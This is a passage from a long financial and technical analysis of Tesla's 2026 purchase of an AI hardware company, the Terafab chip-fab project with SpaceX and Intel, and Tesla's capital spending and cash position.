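Musk has described Tesla's needs broadly enough to cover almost any chip company. When discussing how to get enough chips in the July call, he said Tesla would have to "solve memory, logic and packaging" to produce Optimus at scale. When discussing how to test designs quickly, he said a planned development fab in Austin would let Tesla try "adventurous high-risk, high payoff bets on AI chips". He didn't mention the acquired company, although Tesla disclosed the next day that the purchase had closed.

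By the time the purchase closed, the TSMC version of AI5 had taped out and Samsung's was about to, so any bought technology that goes inside a processor would have to wait for AI6, Dojo 3 or a later chip. Technology that sits outside the processor, on a circuit board or in a server rack, could still be used with AI5.

The table rates how naturally each of six technologies fits Tesla's phrase "successful deployment of the company's technology". The ratings are judgements, not Tesla disclosures.

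| Technology | Most likely use at Tesla | Could Tesla deploy it before AI6? | Fit with "successful deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power delivery | AI5 servers, Dojo 3 | Yes | Good |
| Cooling | Cortex, AI5 servers, Dojo 3 | Yes | Good |
| Chip architecture | Dojo 3, AI7, or a separate data center chip | Only if the company already had a working chip | Very good for a finished chip, fair for a design |
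| Memory | AI7, Dojo 3 | Probably not | Fair |
| Packaging | Dojo 3 | Probably not | Fair |
| Links between chips | AI5 training clusters, Dojo 3 | Yes | Very good |

### Power and cooling

Processors run at low voltages, so they need large currents. 快科技 reported that AI5 will use 250 to 800 watts, depending on where Tesla installs it. At 0.8 volts, a typical level for an advanced chip, 800 watts requires 1,000 amps. At that current, a ten-thousandth of an ohm of resistance between the power converter and the chip would waste 100 watts. Better power delivery reduces this loss by shortening the path, for example by placing the converter directly under the processor.

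Tesla could use new power electronics in AI5 servers from 2027 and later in Dojo 3, and people do talk about deploying such equipment. But Tesla has built power electronics for its cars for nearly two decades, so it seems unlikely to have offered nearly $2 billion for help in one of its strongest fields.

Cooling has a similar problem. Data centers already use liquid to cool chips that consume much more than 800 watts, and Tesla can choose from many suppliers. A robot has less room for cooling, but its battery is the tighter limit. An 800-watt chip alone would drain the 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery of Tesla's 2022 Optimus prototype in under three hours. Tesla will presumably run AI5 near the bottom of its power range in Optimus, which also makes the chip easier to cool.

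Cooling is harder in space, where a chip can lose heat only by radiating it. An 800-watt chip would need about 1.3 square meters of radiator surface at 57°C, even with no sunlight falling on it. Tesla will need good radiators if it sends Dojo 3 into orbit, but "AI hardware company" would be an unlikely description of a firm that makes them.

### A new processor or better memory

The most literal reading of "AI hardware" is a chip architecture, which is the arrangement of a chip's arithmetic units, memory and control circuits. "Deployment" fits this reading because it is the ordinary word for putting a finished processor into service. A startup's data center chip could also have given Tesla a head start on replacing Nvidia.

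Adopting another chip architecture would be difficult because Tesla already has its own, and each additional one needs software to translate Tesla's models into its instructions. Musk gave nearly the same reason for closing Dojo. The acquired company may also have lacked the money to design a chip on the newest manufacturing processes, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The payment terms suggest it had raised less than $222 million. It could instead have had a working chip on an older process, or an unusual design tested only on a small scale. An unusual design might suit AI7, which Musk has called "more adventurous" than AI6.

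Memory speed is a more pressing problem for Tesla. If a robot runs a model with 10 billion parameters 20 times a second, and each parameter takes up one byte, its chip has to read 200 GB from memory every second. If the memory is slower than that, the arithmetic units sit idle. Startups have tried to solve this by doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory, stacking memory on the processor, or compressing the data.

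Capacity is also tight. Micron estimates that a humanoid robot needs 200 GB of DRAM, almost three times what an AI5 will have, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Micron sells memory, so it benefits from a high estimate, and Musk said the October cut would not affect Optimus. Still, technology that let a robot use less memory would save Tesla money on every unit.

The schedule is an argument against a new kind of memory. Tesla was already holding engineering reviews of AI6 in June and had chosen SRAM and LPDDR6 for that chip, so a new memory would probably have to wait for AI7 or Dojo 3, neither of which has a production date. Engineers could be waiting into the 2030s for their milestone awards, and Tesla would probably have chosen an earlier target if it wanted to motivate them.

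### Packaging and links between chips

Advanced packaging joins several chips into one unit, either side by side on a base layer with very fine wiring (2.5D) or stacked on top of each other (3D). AI5 needs neither method, because Tesla mounts the processor and ordinary memory packages on a standard base. ServerNews reported that Dojo 3 will use both methods.

Tesla's Dojo team had deep packaging expertise but lost much of it in 2025, so buying a replacement would make sense. Shishuang Sun moved to DensityAI after the deal, so the deal was not a response to that move. The wording fits packaging less well, because a manufacturer would normally say it had qualified a packaging method or put it into production. Tesla could, however, count the first working Dojo 3 units as deployment.

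Links carry data between chips training the same model. After each training step, the chips have to combine the adjustments each has calculated. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the adjustments from one chip take up about 200 GB. In a simplified example, a chip would need about three seconds to send them over a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, the standard kind inside servers, and less than half a second over the special links on an H100. If the calculations for each step took one second, chips on the slower connection would spend most of their time waiting for data.

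This is the weakest part of Musk's plan to train on AI5. The chip has PCIe, and Tesla has announced no faster link for it. A startup's fast link that plugs into PCIe would still be limited by the PCIe connection, but it could reduce the delay between servers and do some of the combining within the network, so each chip has less to send. Tesla could use the technology more fully in Dojo 3 by building the link into the processor.

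Links therefore look like the best match of the six. Tesla needs them for both of its training plans, they clearly count as AI hardware, and a small company could develop one for far less than a complete processor. They would also fit Tesla's July judgement that success was "improbable" in the accounting sense. AI5 was then about a year from volume production and nobody had trained a large model on it, so even if the link worked well in the laboratory, Tesla could hardly have called its successful deployment in an AI5 cluster likely.

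## What is Terafab, and does the purchase belong to it?

Terafab is a project by Tesla and SpaceX to make their own AI chips in Texas, with Intel as a partner. The evidence connecting the purchase to Terafab is weak. The timing is suggestive, since Musk announced the project in March 2026, a few weeks before Tesla agreed to buy the company. But neither of Tesla's passages about the purchase mentions Terafab, and a small startup couldn't supply what the project most obviously lacks.

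### Why would a chip designer build a fab?

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, pay a foundry to make them. An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money when it stands idle. A foundry can keep its fabs running with orders from many customers.

Musk wants to build one anyway because he thinks the existing manufacturers will never build enough. At the March launch he said the global chip industry produces about 2% of what his companies will need, according to fernandovd's *Terafab*, a skeptical essay. His long-run target is a terawatt of computing a year. Running one year's output of chips would take about twice as much electricity as the United States uses on average.

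The manufacturers are expanding, but much more slowly than that. TSMC plans to spend $56 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026, up 37% from $40.9 billion in 2025, according to figures in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' study of Terafab's public filings. Samsung may begin trial runs at its plant in Taylor, Texas, in mid-to-late December, with commercial production to follow in 2027, according to *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026). Micron announced plans in 2025 to invest about $200 billion in US memory production and research. Musk's 2% figure implies a 50-fold increase in output, which would take more than 12 years if the industry's output grew by 37% a year.

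So Musk is right that nobody else is planning for his number, but the number is doubtful. It assumes enormous sales of humanoid robots and of computing from orbital data centers, neither of which is a real business yet. A foundry has good reason not to build capacity that no customer has promised to pay for. Tesla can get more capacity by making such promises, as it did in its AI6 contract with Samsung. Peddie, in *Terafab*, raised the possibility that the whole project is a negotiating tactic.

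Building a fab also doesn't obviously get Musk chips any sooner. In a conversation with JPMorgan head Jamie Dimon, which SpaceX filed with the SEC, Musk complained that the nearest American memory fab (presumably Micron's) won't reach volume production until 2028, but his own target for Terafab is late 2028.

### The plan in March

Musk presented Terafab on 21 March at a disused power plant in Austin. The Blaze's *Elon Musk's Terafab is coming, and you're not ready* described a plan to design, fabricate, package and test chips under one roof. Different companies usually do these jobs, often in different countries. A chip might go from a fab in Taiwan to a packaging plant in Malaysia before its designers can test it, and if they find a fault, a corrected version must make the same trip. Doing everything on one site would shorten this process. Musk also wants to make both memory and logic (the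 processors that do the computing) there, although the two need different manufacturing processes and few companies make both.

The plan includes two families of chips. SpaceX's filings describe one as "optimized for AI robots and vehicles" and the other as suited to space, where it would run SpaceX's orbital data centers. Chips in orbit are hard to cool and have to tolerate radiation.

Press coverage put Terafab in Austin, but Musk soon clarified that the Austin facility was one part of it and would focus on chip design. The main plant would need thousands of acres, and he was still considering several sites, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX, xAI, and Tesla to build large-scale computer chip factory in Texas*. (xAI, Musk's AI company, had become part of SpaceX in February.) The main site is now at Gibbons Creek in Grimes County, roughly 100 miles east of Austin. People use the name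 Terafab for both places, but Tesla's role in them is very different.

### What Intel adds

Intel joined Terafab in April. It described itself as a "strategic partner" of the project in its earnings release on 23 April, the same day Tesla filed the 10-Q disclosing the purchase.

Before Intel joined, Terafab had customers but no way to make chips for them. A chip manufacturing process has roughly a thousand steps, and a company starting from nothing would need many years to develop a leading-edge one. Musk said the main plant will use Intel's 14A process, a generation beyond the 2 nm technology in the March announcement. According to Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*, he told analysts that 14A "will be probably fairly mature" by the time Terafab scales up, which implies that it wasn't mature in April.

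Intel has reason to want the deal. In 2025 it warned investors that it might drop 14A if it couldn't find a large outside customer. But SpaceX stated in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project". Cape Fear Advisors had also found no process license in the public record as of early July.

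### The research fab at Tesla's factory

Tesla's own part of the project is much smaller. In the April earnings call, which Equibles transcribed, Musk said Tesla had finalized plans for a "research chip fab" on its Austin factory campus and would start building it in 2026. By July Tesla was reporting progress on construction and equipment purchases. In its second-quarter update, quoted by EVwire, Tesla called the project early but "critical to building our own chipmaking capabilities".

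A research fab makes chips in small numbers so that engineers can learn from them. Musk hopes to use one to try his riskier chip ideas. A commercial foundry has little interest in running a strange design or an untested material through a line that earns money from other customers, because a mistake could contaminate the equipment. Tesla could take that risk at its own fab.

The project's first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is due in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. EUV machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. This one could sit idle for some time while builders finish the research fab, so the fab probably won't produce advanced chips before late 2027.

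### Cost, capacity and dates

The published cost of Terafab has changed several times, partly because the figures cover different things.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March | $20 billion | The project as announced, near Austin |
| April | $25 billion | The project as reported when Intel joined |
| May | $55 billion | The initial phases in Grimes County |
| May | $119 billion | All phases in Grimes County |
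| August | $16.8 billion | Initial spending in Grimes County |

The August figure comes from Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026), which also reported at least 3,000 jobs and more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. Hong (2026) noted in *Everything's bigger in Texas* that this would make the plant five times the size of today's largest building.

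SpaceX's binding commitments are far smaller. Its agreement with Grimes County requires $5 billion of investment by the end of 2030, about 4% of the $119 billion, with a 10% margin. It also requires 1,800 jobs by 2035, counting staff who transfer from Musk's other companies. SpaceX can leave on 30 days' notice, and leaving before June 2027 would cost it roughly the $10 million it owed the county in August. These terms make the $119 billion an aspiration rather than a budget, but they don't show that SpaceX intends to walk away, because large industrial projects often negotiate similar ones.

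In October, Musk said he was aiming for volume production at Gibbons Creek in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. He called the date highly aspirational, with "big error bars", and said ASML and other suppliers had sped up their shipments.

The project's application for state tax breaks fits a later date. In it, TeraFab AI, LLC, the SpaceX subsidiary behind the plant, estimated that its taxable property on the site would be worth $40 million in 2026, $176 million in 2027, $4.2 billion in 2028 and about $18 billion by 2030. The 2030 figure is close to the $16.8 billion of initial spending, which suggests the first phase would be finished around then. Taxable value lags behind spending, and SpaceX may have accelerated the work since it applied. Even so, the $4.2 billion estimated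 for 2028 would be very little for an advanced fab in volume production.

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* relayed a report that Terafab had told equipment makers it wanted to process a million silicon wafers a month after 2032. About 700,000 would be for memory, which could rival Samsung's entire DRAM output, and more than 300,000 would be for logic. Terafab's buyers had already visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that suppliers and analysts doubted both the schedule and the demand.

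Even a million wafers a month wouldn't produce enough chips for Musk to reach a terawatt. A wafer holds about 130 chips the size of AI5, of which perhaps 85 would work on a mature process. At 300,000 logic wafers a month, that is about 306 million chips a year. If each drew 800 watts, the top of AI5's range, together they would draw about 0.24 terawatts.

### Who owns and controls it?

| | Tesla | SpaceX |
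|---|---|---|
| Research fab in Austin | Hosts it and reports on its construction | No disclosed share |
| Main plant in Grimes County | No disclosed spending commitment | Sole parent of TeraFab AI, LLC, and party to the county agreements |
| Chips it wants | For cars and robots | For data centers in space |
| Management | Hired Gary Jiang, the first "Director, Terafab" | Has a chief financial officer who signed the county agreements |

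SpaceX's prospectus described a "general framework" with Tesla, under which the two companies would negotiate each project separately. As of May, they had not settled the financial terms, the ownership of intellectual property or the length of the collaboration, Electrek (2026) reported from the filing.

These open questions create a conflict of interest, because Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX. SpaceX's *DRS/A #1*, a draft of the prospectus, states that he will control the outcome of its shareholder votes. Suppose he owned 40% of SpaceX, and the two companies set a chip price that moved $1 billion from Tesla to SpaceX. He would lose about $200 million through his 19.9% stake in Tesla and gain $400 million through his SpaceX shares, while Tesla's other shareholders would only lose. If his stake in Tesla were the larger one, he would gain by favoring Tesla. The conflict is a problem even if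 everyone acts in good faith, because a share in a fab that doesn't exist yet has no market price.

SpaceX's charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete directly with it, according to Fortune (2026). In May, a Wyoming company bought about 2,800 acres near the site, including the pump station on the river. The company's paperwork links it to the head of Musk's family office and to xAI's general counsel. Cape Fear Advisors could not establish whether the water supply belongs to SpaceX or to Musk personally.

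The companies' main safeguard was to exclude Musk from the discussions. In October, he said both boards had formed special committees of independent directors to discuss a closer relationship. He called it "an odd kabuki dance where two groups of people are talking" without him, in remarks quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (2026). This is the standard way to handle such a conflict, and it offers real protection if the directors are independent. The overlap between the boards weakens that protection a little, as the chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*.

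A merger would have removed most of the problem, because the same shareholders would have owned both sides of every deal. Musk argued that it would also let the companies cooperate more closely on chip design, according to *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026). But Tesla announced in its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 7 December that the two committees could not agree on merger terms, including valuation, and that it had dissolved its own committee.

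Terafab therefore remains a joint project of two companies with different shareholders, and Tesla no longer has the committee that was negotiating with SpaceX. Tesla's board should probably form another to negotiate the terms for Terafab. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reported in November that Musk might reconsider control of the project.

### Could a newcomer make chips that work?

The skeptics' most serious objection is about yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Dust and tiny process errors ruin chips at random, and both are much more common in a new fab than in an old one.

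Suppose a fab makes chips the size of AI5, about 430 square millimeters, and each wafer costs $20,000 to process. On a mature line with 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 65% of the chips work, so each wafer yields 85 good chips at roughly $240 each. With 0.5 defects per square centimeter, only about 12% work, so each wafer yields 15 good chips at about $1,300 each. Foundries spend years reducing defects from the higher rate to the lower one, fixing one cause of failure at a time, and few engineers know how to do it.

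Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022, uses technology from IBM and aims to begin mass production in 2027. By July 2026 it had EUV equipment running and a 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Terafab already has Tesla and SpaceX wanting its chips, but Musk wants volume production about two and a half years after his announcement, roughly half the time Rapidus has allowed itself.

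TSMC's spending for 2026 is also more than twice Tesla's capital budget for the year, and TSMC has decades of experience and hundreds of customers. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX says in its prospectus that it expects to keep buying "a significant portion of our compute hardware" from other companies, and warns that Terafab may not meet its goals on time "or at all". The expectation of continued purchases is more informative than the warning, because companies routinely list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

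Terafab doesn't have to invent a process if it can license Intel's 14A, and Intel has people who have brought new fabs into production. One of them, Jiang, spent 17 or 18 years at Intel (accounts differ) and helped install and ramp up 18A, the generation before 14A. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, reported his move to Terafab in June. Hiring one director helps, but a large fab needs thousands of trained staff, and Intel needs many of the same people for its own plants.

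Intel's help also covers only the smaller part of the plan, because about 70% of the wafers would be memory and Intel left the DRAM business in the 1980s. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have most of the knowledge needed to make memory, and they have no obvious reason to share it with a customer that wants to become a rival.

The research fab looks sensible, but the main plant seems very unlikely to open close to Musk's schedule. Tesla would learn from a small fab how its chips fail and become a better-informed customer of Samsung and TSMC, even if Gibbons Creek never opens.

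### Could the acquired company be part of it?

The timing of the purchase is weak evidence that it belongs to Terafab. Musk announced Terafab in March, and in April Intel joined and Tesla signed the purchase agreement. But Terafab made news almost continuously in 2026. The county application followed in May, the tax agreements and Jiang's appointment in June, the $16.8 billion plan in August and the new production date in October. A purchase in nearly any month after February would have fallen close to a Terafab announcement. Tesla was also finishing AI5, designing AI6 and restarting Dojo in April, so the date fits those projects equally well.

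A better test is whether Terafab needed something this company could sell. In July, Cape Fear Advisors said Terafab lacked lithography machines, a manufacturing process and people who know how to run it. Only ASML supplies the machines, and Terafab's plan relies on Intel for the process and the people. A startup as small as the payment terms suggest could not replace ASML or Intel.

The company could have supplied something narrower, such as a machine that writes circuits directly onto a wafer with a beam of electrons, which might benefit the research fab. Ordinary lithography shines light through a set of patterned masks, which can cost many millions of dollars and take weeks to make for an advanced chip. Electron-beam writing needs no masks, so engineers can change a design overnight, but it is far too slow for mass production. A firm that builds small experimental fabs, such as the rumored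 candidate Fab2, would suit the site for similar reasons. But Tesla's phrase "AI hardware company" doesn't describe either kind of business well.

Packaging is more plausible. Terafab is supposed to package chips on site, and a small team can develop a new way of joining chips without owning a fab. However, Tesla needs advanced packaging for Dojo 3 wherever the chips come from, so buying a packaging company wouldn't by itself suggest that the purchase was for Terafab.

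The ownership of the main plant is a stronger argument against a connection. Tesla alone is paying for the acquired company, while SpaceX is the sole parent of the company behind the plant. If Tesla had bought fab technology for Gibbons Creek, it would need an agreement letting SpaceX use the patent, and in May the two had not settled who would own intellectual property. The sellers' awards, worth up to $1.73 billion, would also have depended partly on a plant that Tesla didn't control and SpaceX could abandon on a month's notice, and engineers with other options would probably have asked for a different milestone.

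This objection doesn't apply to the research fab, which is on Tesla's own campus. Tesla could deploy a new technology there without SpaceX's agreement, possibly in 2027 or 2028. If the purchase is directly linked to Terafab, the link is most likely through the research fab.

The most likely link is indirect. If the acquired company designs processors or the connections between them, its work could end up in a chip that Terafab manufactures in the 2030s, as could Tesla's other designs. Tesla could just as well have TSMC or Samsung make that chip, so the milestones could be met even if neither fab is ever finished.

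## What does Tesla's plan to spend more than $25 billion in 2026 pay for?

Tesla's capital spending in 2026 pays for computers to train AI models, car and robot production lines, and early work on making chips and solar cells. It doesn't pay for the acquired company. In October Tesla lowered its forecast for the year from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, and it had spent $13.01 billion by the end of September. Tesla can easily afford the lower figure and could probably get through 2027 without raising money, but the spending is adding costs when its operating profit is already low.

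Tesla's $25 billion plan covers only capital expenditure. The acquisition is separate, because Tesla paid for the company in stock and equity awards, although it disclosed the plan and the purchase within a day of each other in April and both concern AI.

The cash flow statement in Tesla's second-quarter update suggests that the deal used little cash. Its line for purchases of intangible assets, such as patents, shows only $7 million. That line was empty in each of the previous four quarters, so the $7 million may well be the lawyers' and advisers' fees that count toward the cost of the patent.

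The acquisition could still lead to capital expenditure later. If Tesla deploys the acquired company's technology in its data centers or factories, it will have to build or buy the hardware in quantity.

### Where the money goes

Tesla's 10-Qs describe the plan in four parts but give no amount for any of them. The table shows each part next to what Tesla reported in July.

| Part of the plan | Progress by July 2026 |
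|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure and data centers | Computing capacity in Texas more than doubled in six months, to over 205 megawatts |
| Production and research lines | Cybercab production started, Optimus lines going into the Fremont factory, work under way on the Austin chip fab |
| Robotaxis and robots that Tesla operates itself | Robotaxi service in seven metropolitan areas, one of them with safety drivers |
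| Retail and charging sites | More than 2,400 charging stalls added in the second quarter |

Taneja gave a similar list on the July earnings call, according to CFO Dive, but he named the chip fab and solar manufacturing as separate items. He included the expansion of ordinary car manufacturing too. Tesla is also building battery and lithium plants, so not all of the $20 billion or $25 billion is spending on AI.

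Outsiders can estimate only the computing part, and only roughly. Doubling to 205 megawatts means Tesla added at least 103 megawatts in the first half of the year. An AI data center commonly costs $30 million to $50 million per megawatt, chips included, so the addition would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Tesla's capital expenditure in those six months was $8.28 billion, so computing may have accounted for around half of it. The share could easily be higher or lower, because Tesla may have paid for some chips in 2025 and may not yet have paid for others.

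There is no comparable way to estimate Tesla's spending on making its own chips. Tesla has described progress on the Austin research fab without giving a cost, and the published budgets for Terafab mostly concern SpaceX's main plant. IT之家's *特斯拉签署300亿美元信贷协议，加码AI算力与太阳能产能* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, said that most of the year's spending would go to AI computing, solar cells and the chip project with SpaceX, but didn't give an amount for each.

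### From $20 billion to $25 billion and back

Tesla's capital expenditure was $8.53 billion in 2025 and a record $11.34 billion in 2024. Even $20 billion would be about 1.8 times that record.

Tesla began 2026 with a capital spending forecast of about $20 billion and raised it to more than $25 billion in April. Capital Brief's *‘Very significant increase’: Tesla ramps 2026 capital spend plan to $35b* (the $35 billion is in Australian dollars) quotes Musk telling investors to expect "a very significant increase in capital expenditures". Taneja repeated the figure of more than $25 billion in July. In October, Lambert found a new forecast, "in excess of $20 billion", in the third-quarter 10-Q. Tesla had left it out of the shareholder letter released the same day, as it had left out the purchase in April.

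Tesla hasn't ruled out spending $25 billion, because "in excess of" gives only a minimum. But to reach that, it would have to spend about $12 billion in the fourth quarter, more than twice as much as it has spent in any quarter so far. To reach $20 billion, it would have to spend about $7 billion that quarter, which would also be a record.

The next table compares spending with the cash coming in, in billions of dollars. Operating cash flow is the cash the business generates before investment, and free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. The last two columns show amounts at the end of each quarter.

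| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cash and short-term investments | Debt and finance leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.39 | 3.81 | 1.42 | 44.06 | 8.38 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.49 | 3.94 | 1.44 | 44.74 | 9.23 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.79 | 4.70 | −1.09 | 43.52 | 9.34 |
| Q3 2026 | 4.73 | 6.26 | 1.53 | 45.45 | — |

In April Taneja warned that free cash flow would probably be negative for the rest of the year, according to AllMind AI's *Tesla plans over $25B in capital spend for robotics, chips and AI*. Analysts expected Tesla to burn $4.92 billion in the third quarter, but it generated $1.53 billion, according to KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*.

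Much of that surplus came from the timing of payments. Tesla's capital expenditure excludes equipment it has received but not yet paid for. These unpaid bills fell from $2.81 billion to $2.63 billion in the second quarter, then rose to $3.67 billion by the end of September. Adjusted for these changes, spending was about $5.6 billion in the second quarter and $5.8 billion in the third. So Tesla's building work didn't slow down in the third quarter, although it paid out less cash.

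According to Lambert's breakdown, $2.59 billion of the $6.26 billion in operating cash flow came from changes in working capital, which includes unpaid supplier bills, unsold cars and payments from customers. Without those changes, free cash flow would have been about −$1.1 billion, almost the same as in the second quarter. Some of the money came from customers, as the current part of Tesla's deferred revenue, which is mostly money customers have paid for things Tesla still owes them, rose by $1.2 billion during the quarter. Tesla gets to keep that money, but it can't count on a similar rise every quarter.

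### The $2 billion stake in SpaceX

The $25 billion does not include Tesla's purchase of the AI hardware company or its $2.00 billion cash investment in SpaceX. Tesla records the SpaceX payment as an investment, so it appears in neither capital expenditure nor free cash flow. If the payment had been deducted, first-quarter free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

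In January Tesla announced that it had agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX took over xAI the next month, so when Tesla completed the investment in March, it bought SpaceX shares instead.

The stake's value then rose by $1.005 billion, or about 50%, in the second quarter. Tesla's profit includes changes in the stake's value even if Tesla sells none of it. After tax, the gain came to $763 million, or 68% of the $1.11 billion that Tesla earned for its common stockholders. De Lombaerde (2026), in *CFO*, also noted that a paper gain accounted for most of the quarter's profit.

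Unusual tax items also added a net $274 million to Tesla's profit, mainly because the company became more confident that it could use some California tax credits and deductions. Without the SpaceX gain and the tax items, it would have earned about $77 million on revenue of $28.2 billion.

Tesla listed the gain on its own line and excluded it from adjusted profit, the figure most analysts follow. Adjusted profit was $1.15 billion, more than 38% below analysts' expectations, according to S&P Global, so the gain didn't hide the bad quarter from them. But it could have misled anyone who looked only at headline profit, which more than doubled from $477 million in the first quarter to $1.11 billion in the second, while operating income fell from $941 million to $398 million.

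The gain also didn't pay for anything, because Tesla would have to sell the shares to get cash. At their June value of about $3.0 billion, the shares would cover less than two months of capital expenditure at $20 billion a year.

### Is it worth spending this fast?

Musk told analysts in July that 2026 would be "a massive capex year" with "really the best capex returns that we've ever seen". According to De Lombaerde, he also said Tesla's teams were spending "as fast as we can", within limits. Taneja expects capital spending to keep growing for two or three years.

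The argument for moving quickly is that Tesla's newer businesses can't grow until it builds the capacity for them. Tesla trains its driving software and its robots on the same computing clusters, so a shortage of computing would delay both. Tesla also argues that it needs its own chip fab to be sure of getting enough logic and memory chips. The same reasoning applies to its older business, making cars, where Tesla says battery packs are the main limit on near-term production.

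Some evidence suggests that Tesla's earlier spending on AI is paying off. Tesla had 1.48 million active users of its supervised driving software at the end of June, 56% more than a year earlier. If each of the 530,000 additional users paid $99 a month, the usual US price, they would bring in about $630 million a year, or about 3% of a year's capital expenditure at the current rate. This estimate is generous because the user count includes people who paid once in advance.

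The robotaxi service has earned little money so far. Tesla's July chart of total paid robotaxi miles since launch goes up only to 2.5 million. Even at $3 a mile, that would be less than $7.5 million in total. KSL reported that the fleet has grown more slowly than Tesla promised. Optimus had not started production in July. Musk could still be right about the returns, since a factory earns nothing while it is being built, but Tesla's results so far don't support a claim as strong as "the best".

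Critics of the plan worry most about profit. Tesla's operating income fell to 1.4% of revenue in the second quarter, and *Tesla takes on $30 billion in credit as it approaches unprofitability* (Dow, 2026) contrasted the company's falling profits with its rising spending. Three weeks after that article, Tesla reported that operating income had recovered to $718 million in the third quarter, or about 2.6% of revenue, but was still 56% lower than a year earlier (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Operating income for the first nine months was $2.06 billion, down about 30% from the same period of 2025.

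Tesla's operations generated $4.70 billion in cash in the second quarter, even though "approaching unprofitability" fairly describes its operating income. This was possible because operating income is what remains after subtracting depreciation, which spreads the cost of past equipment over its useful life, and pay in shares. Neither expense uses cash in the quarter, and together they came to $2.77 billion, about seven times Tesla's operating income.

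This year's spending will also reduce future profits through depreciation. If $20 billion of new assets lasted eight years on average, they would add $625 million to Tesla's costs each quarter, not far below its operating income for the third quarter. The charge could be higher in the early years because AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings. The increase has probably begun, as depreciation and related charges rose from $1.62 billion in the second quarter to $1.85 billion in the third. To keep its profit from falling further, Tesla needs the new assets to bring in at least enough extra income to cover the added depreciation, and fairly soon after it finishes them.

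Other analysts worry instead that Tesla is spending too little. Ryan Lee of Direxion, a company that sells funds tied to Tesla's shares, told Reuters that the third-quarter figure suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach to the AI arms race" than he would expect from Musk. The rise in unpaid bills weakens his interpretation, because Tesla received about as much equipment as in the previous quarter. And if Tesla really was spending as fast as it could, it probably lowered its forecast because of limits on how quickly it can build, not to save money.

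Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com argued in the same article that the surplus came from "spending billions less than planned" rather than from stronger profits. He is right about profits, but analysts had expected $7.5 billion of capital expenditure, so lower spending explains only about $2.8 billion of the $6.45 billion difference between their forecast and the result. The other $3.7 billion came from higher operating cash flow, most of which was probably working capital.

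Investors haven't shown a clear preference for higher or lower spending either. The shares fell more than 13% on 23 July, after a quarter of record spending, but Tesla had also badly missed its earnings forecast. They fell 1.8% in after-hours trading in October, when Tesla spent less than expected and beat the forecast.

### Can Tesla pay for 2027 without raising money?

Tesla can probably keep funding its spending unless it more than doubles that spending again. At the end of September it had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it spends $7 billion in the fourth quarter and its operations bring in an average amount of cash, it will start 2027 with about $43 billion.

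Tesla's operations generated $18.7 billion in cash in the year to September, of which about $4.2 billion came from changes in working capital. A cautious forecast for 2027 is therefore $15 billion, and a more hopeful one is $19 billion. Tesla hasn't given a spending figure for 2027, so the amounts in the first column are illustrative. The calculation leaves out new borrowing and further investments like the SpaceX stake.

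| Capital expenditure in 2027 | Cash left if operations bring in $15 billion | Cash left if operations bring in $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $33 billion | $37 billion |
| $35 billion | $23 billion | $27 billion |
| $45 billion | $13 billion | $17 billion |

Tesla could pay for any of these without borrowing or selling shares, but the bottom row would leave it with $13 billion in cash. That would make it vulnerable to a bad year for car sales, because it owed $34.4 billion in supplier bills and other short-term costs at the end of September. Taneja also expects spending to keep rising into 2028 or 2029.

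Spending its cash would also reduce Tesla's profit. Tesla earned $422 million in interest in the second quarter, more than the $398 million it earned from its operations. At the same interest rate, spending $20 billion of its cash would reduce its income by about $770 million a year.

On 29 September, Tesla signed agreements for $30 billion of credit, replacing an unused $5 billion line. The new credit includes a $20 billion term loan, an $8 billion credit line that lasts five years and a $2 billion line that lasts 364 days. According to Inside the Suits' *The $30 billion Tesla has not drawn* (2026), Tesla can take the term loan in up to ten installments over as long as 18 months, a period that would cover all of 2027. Tesla had used none of the $30 billion by the end of September, and said it "does not currently plan to draw" on it in 2026.

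Borrowing the money would change the kind of debt Tesla has. Almost all of its $9.1 billion of debt in June, excluding leases, was non-recourse, meaning lenders can claim particular assets but not the rest of the company. The new credit is unsecured, so those lenders would have a claim on Tesla as a whole. At an assumed interest rate of 5.5%, the full term loan would cost $1.1 billion a year in interest, more than half of Tesla's operating income for the first nine months of 2026.

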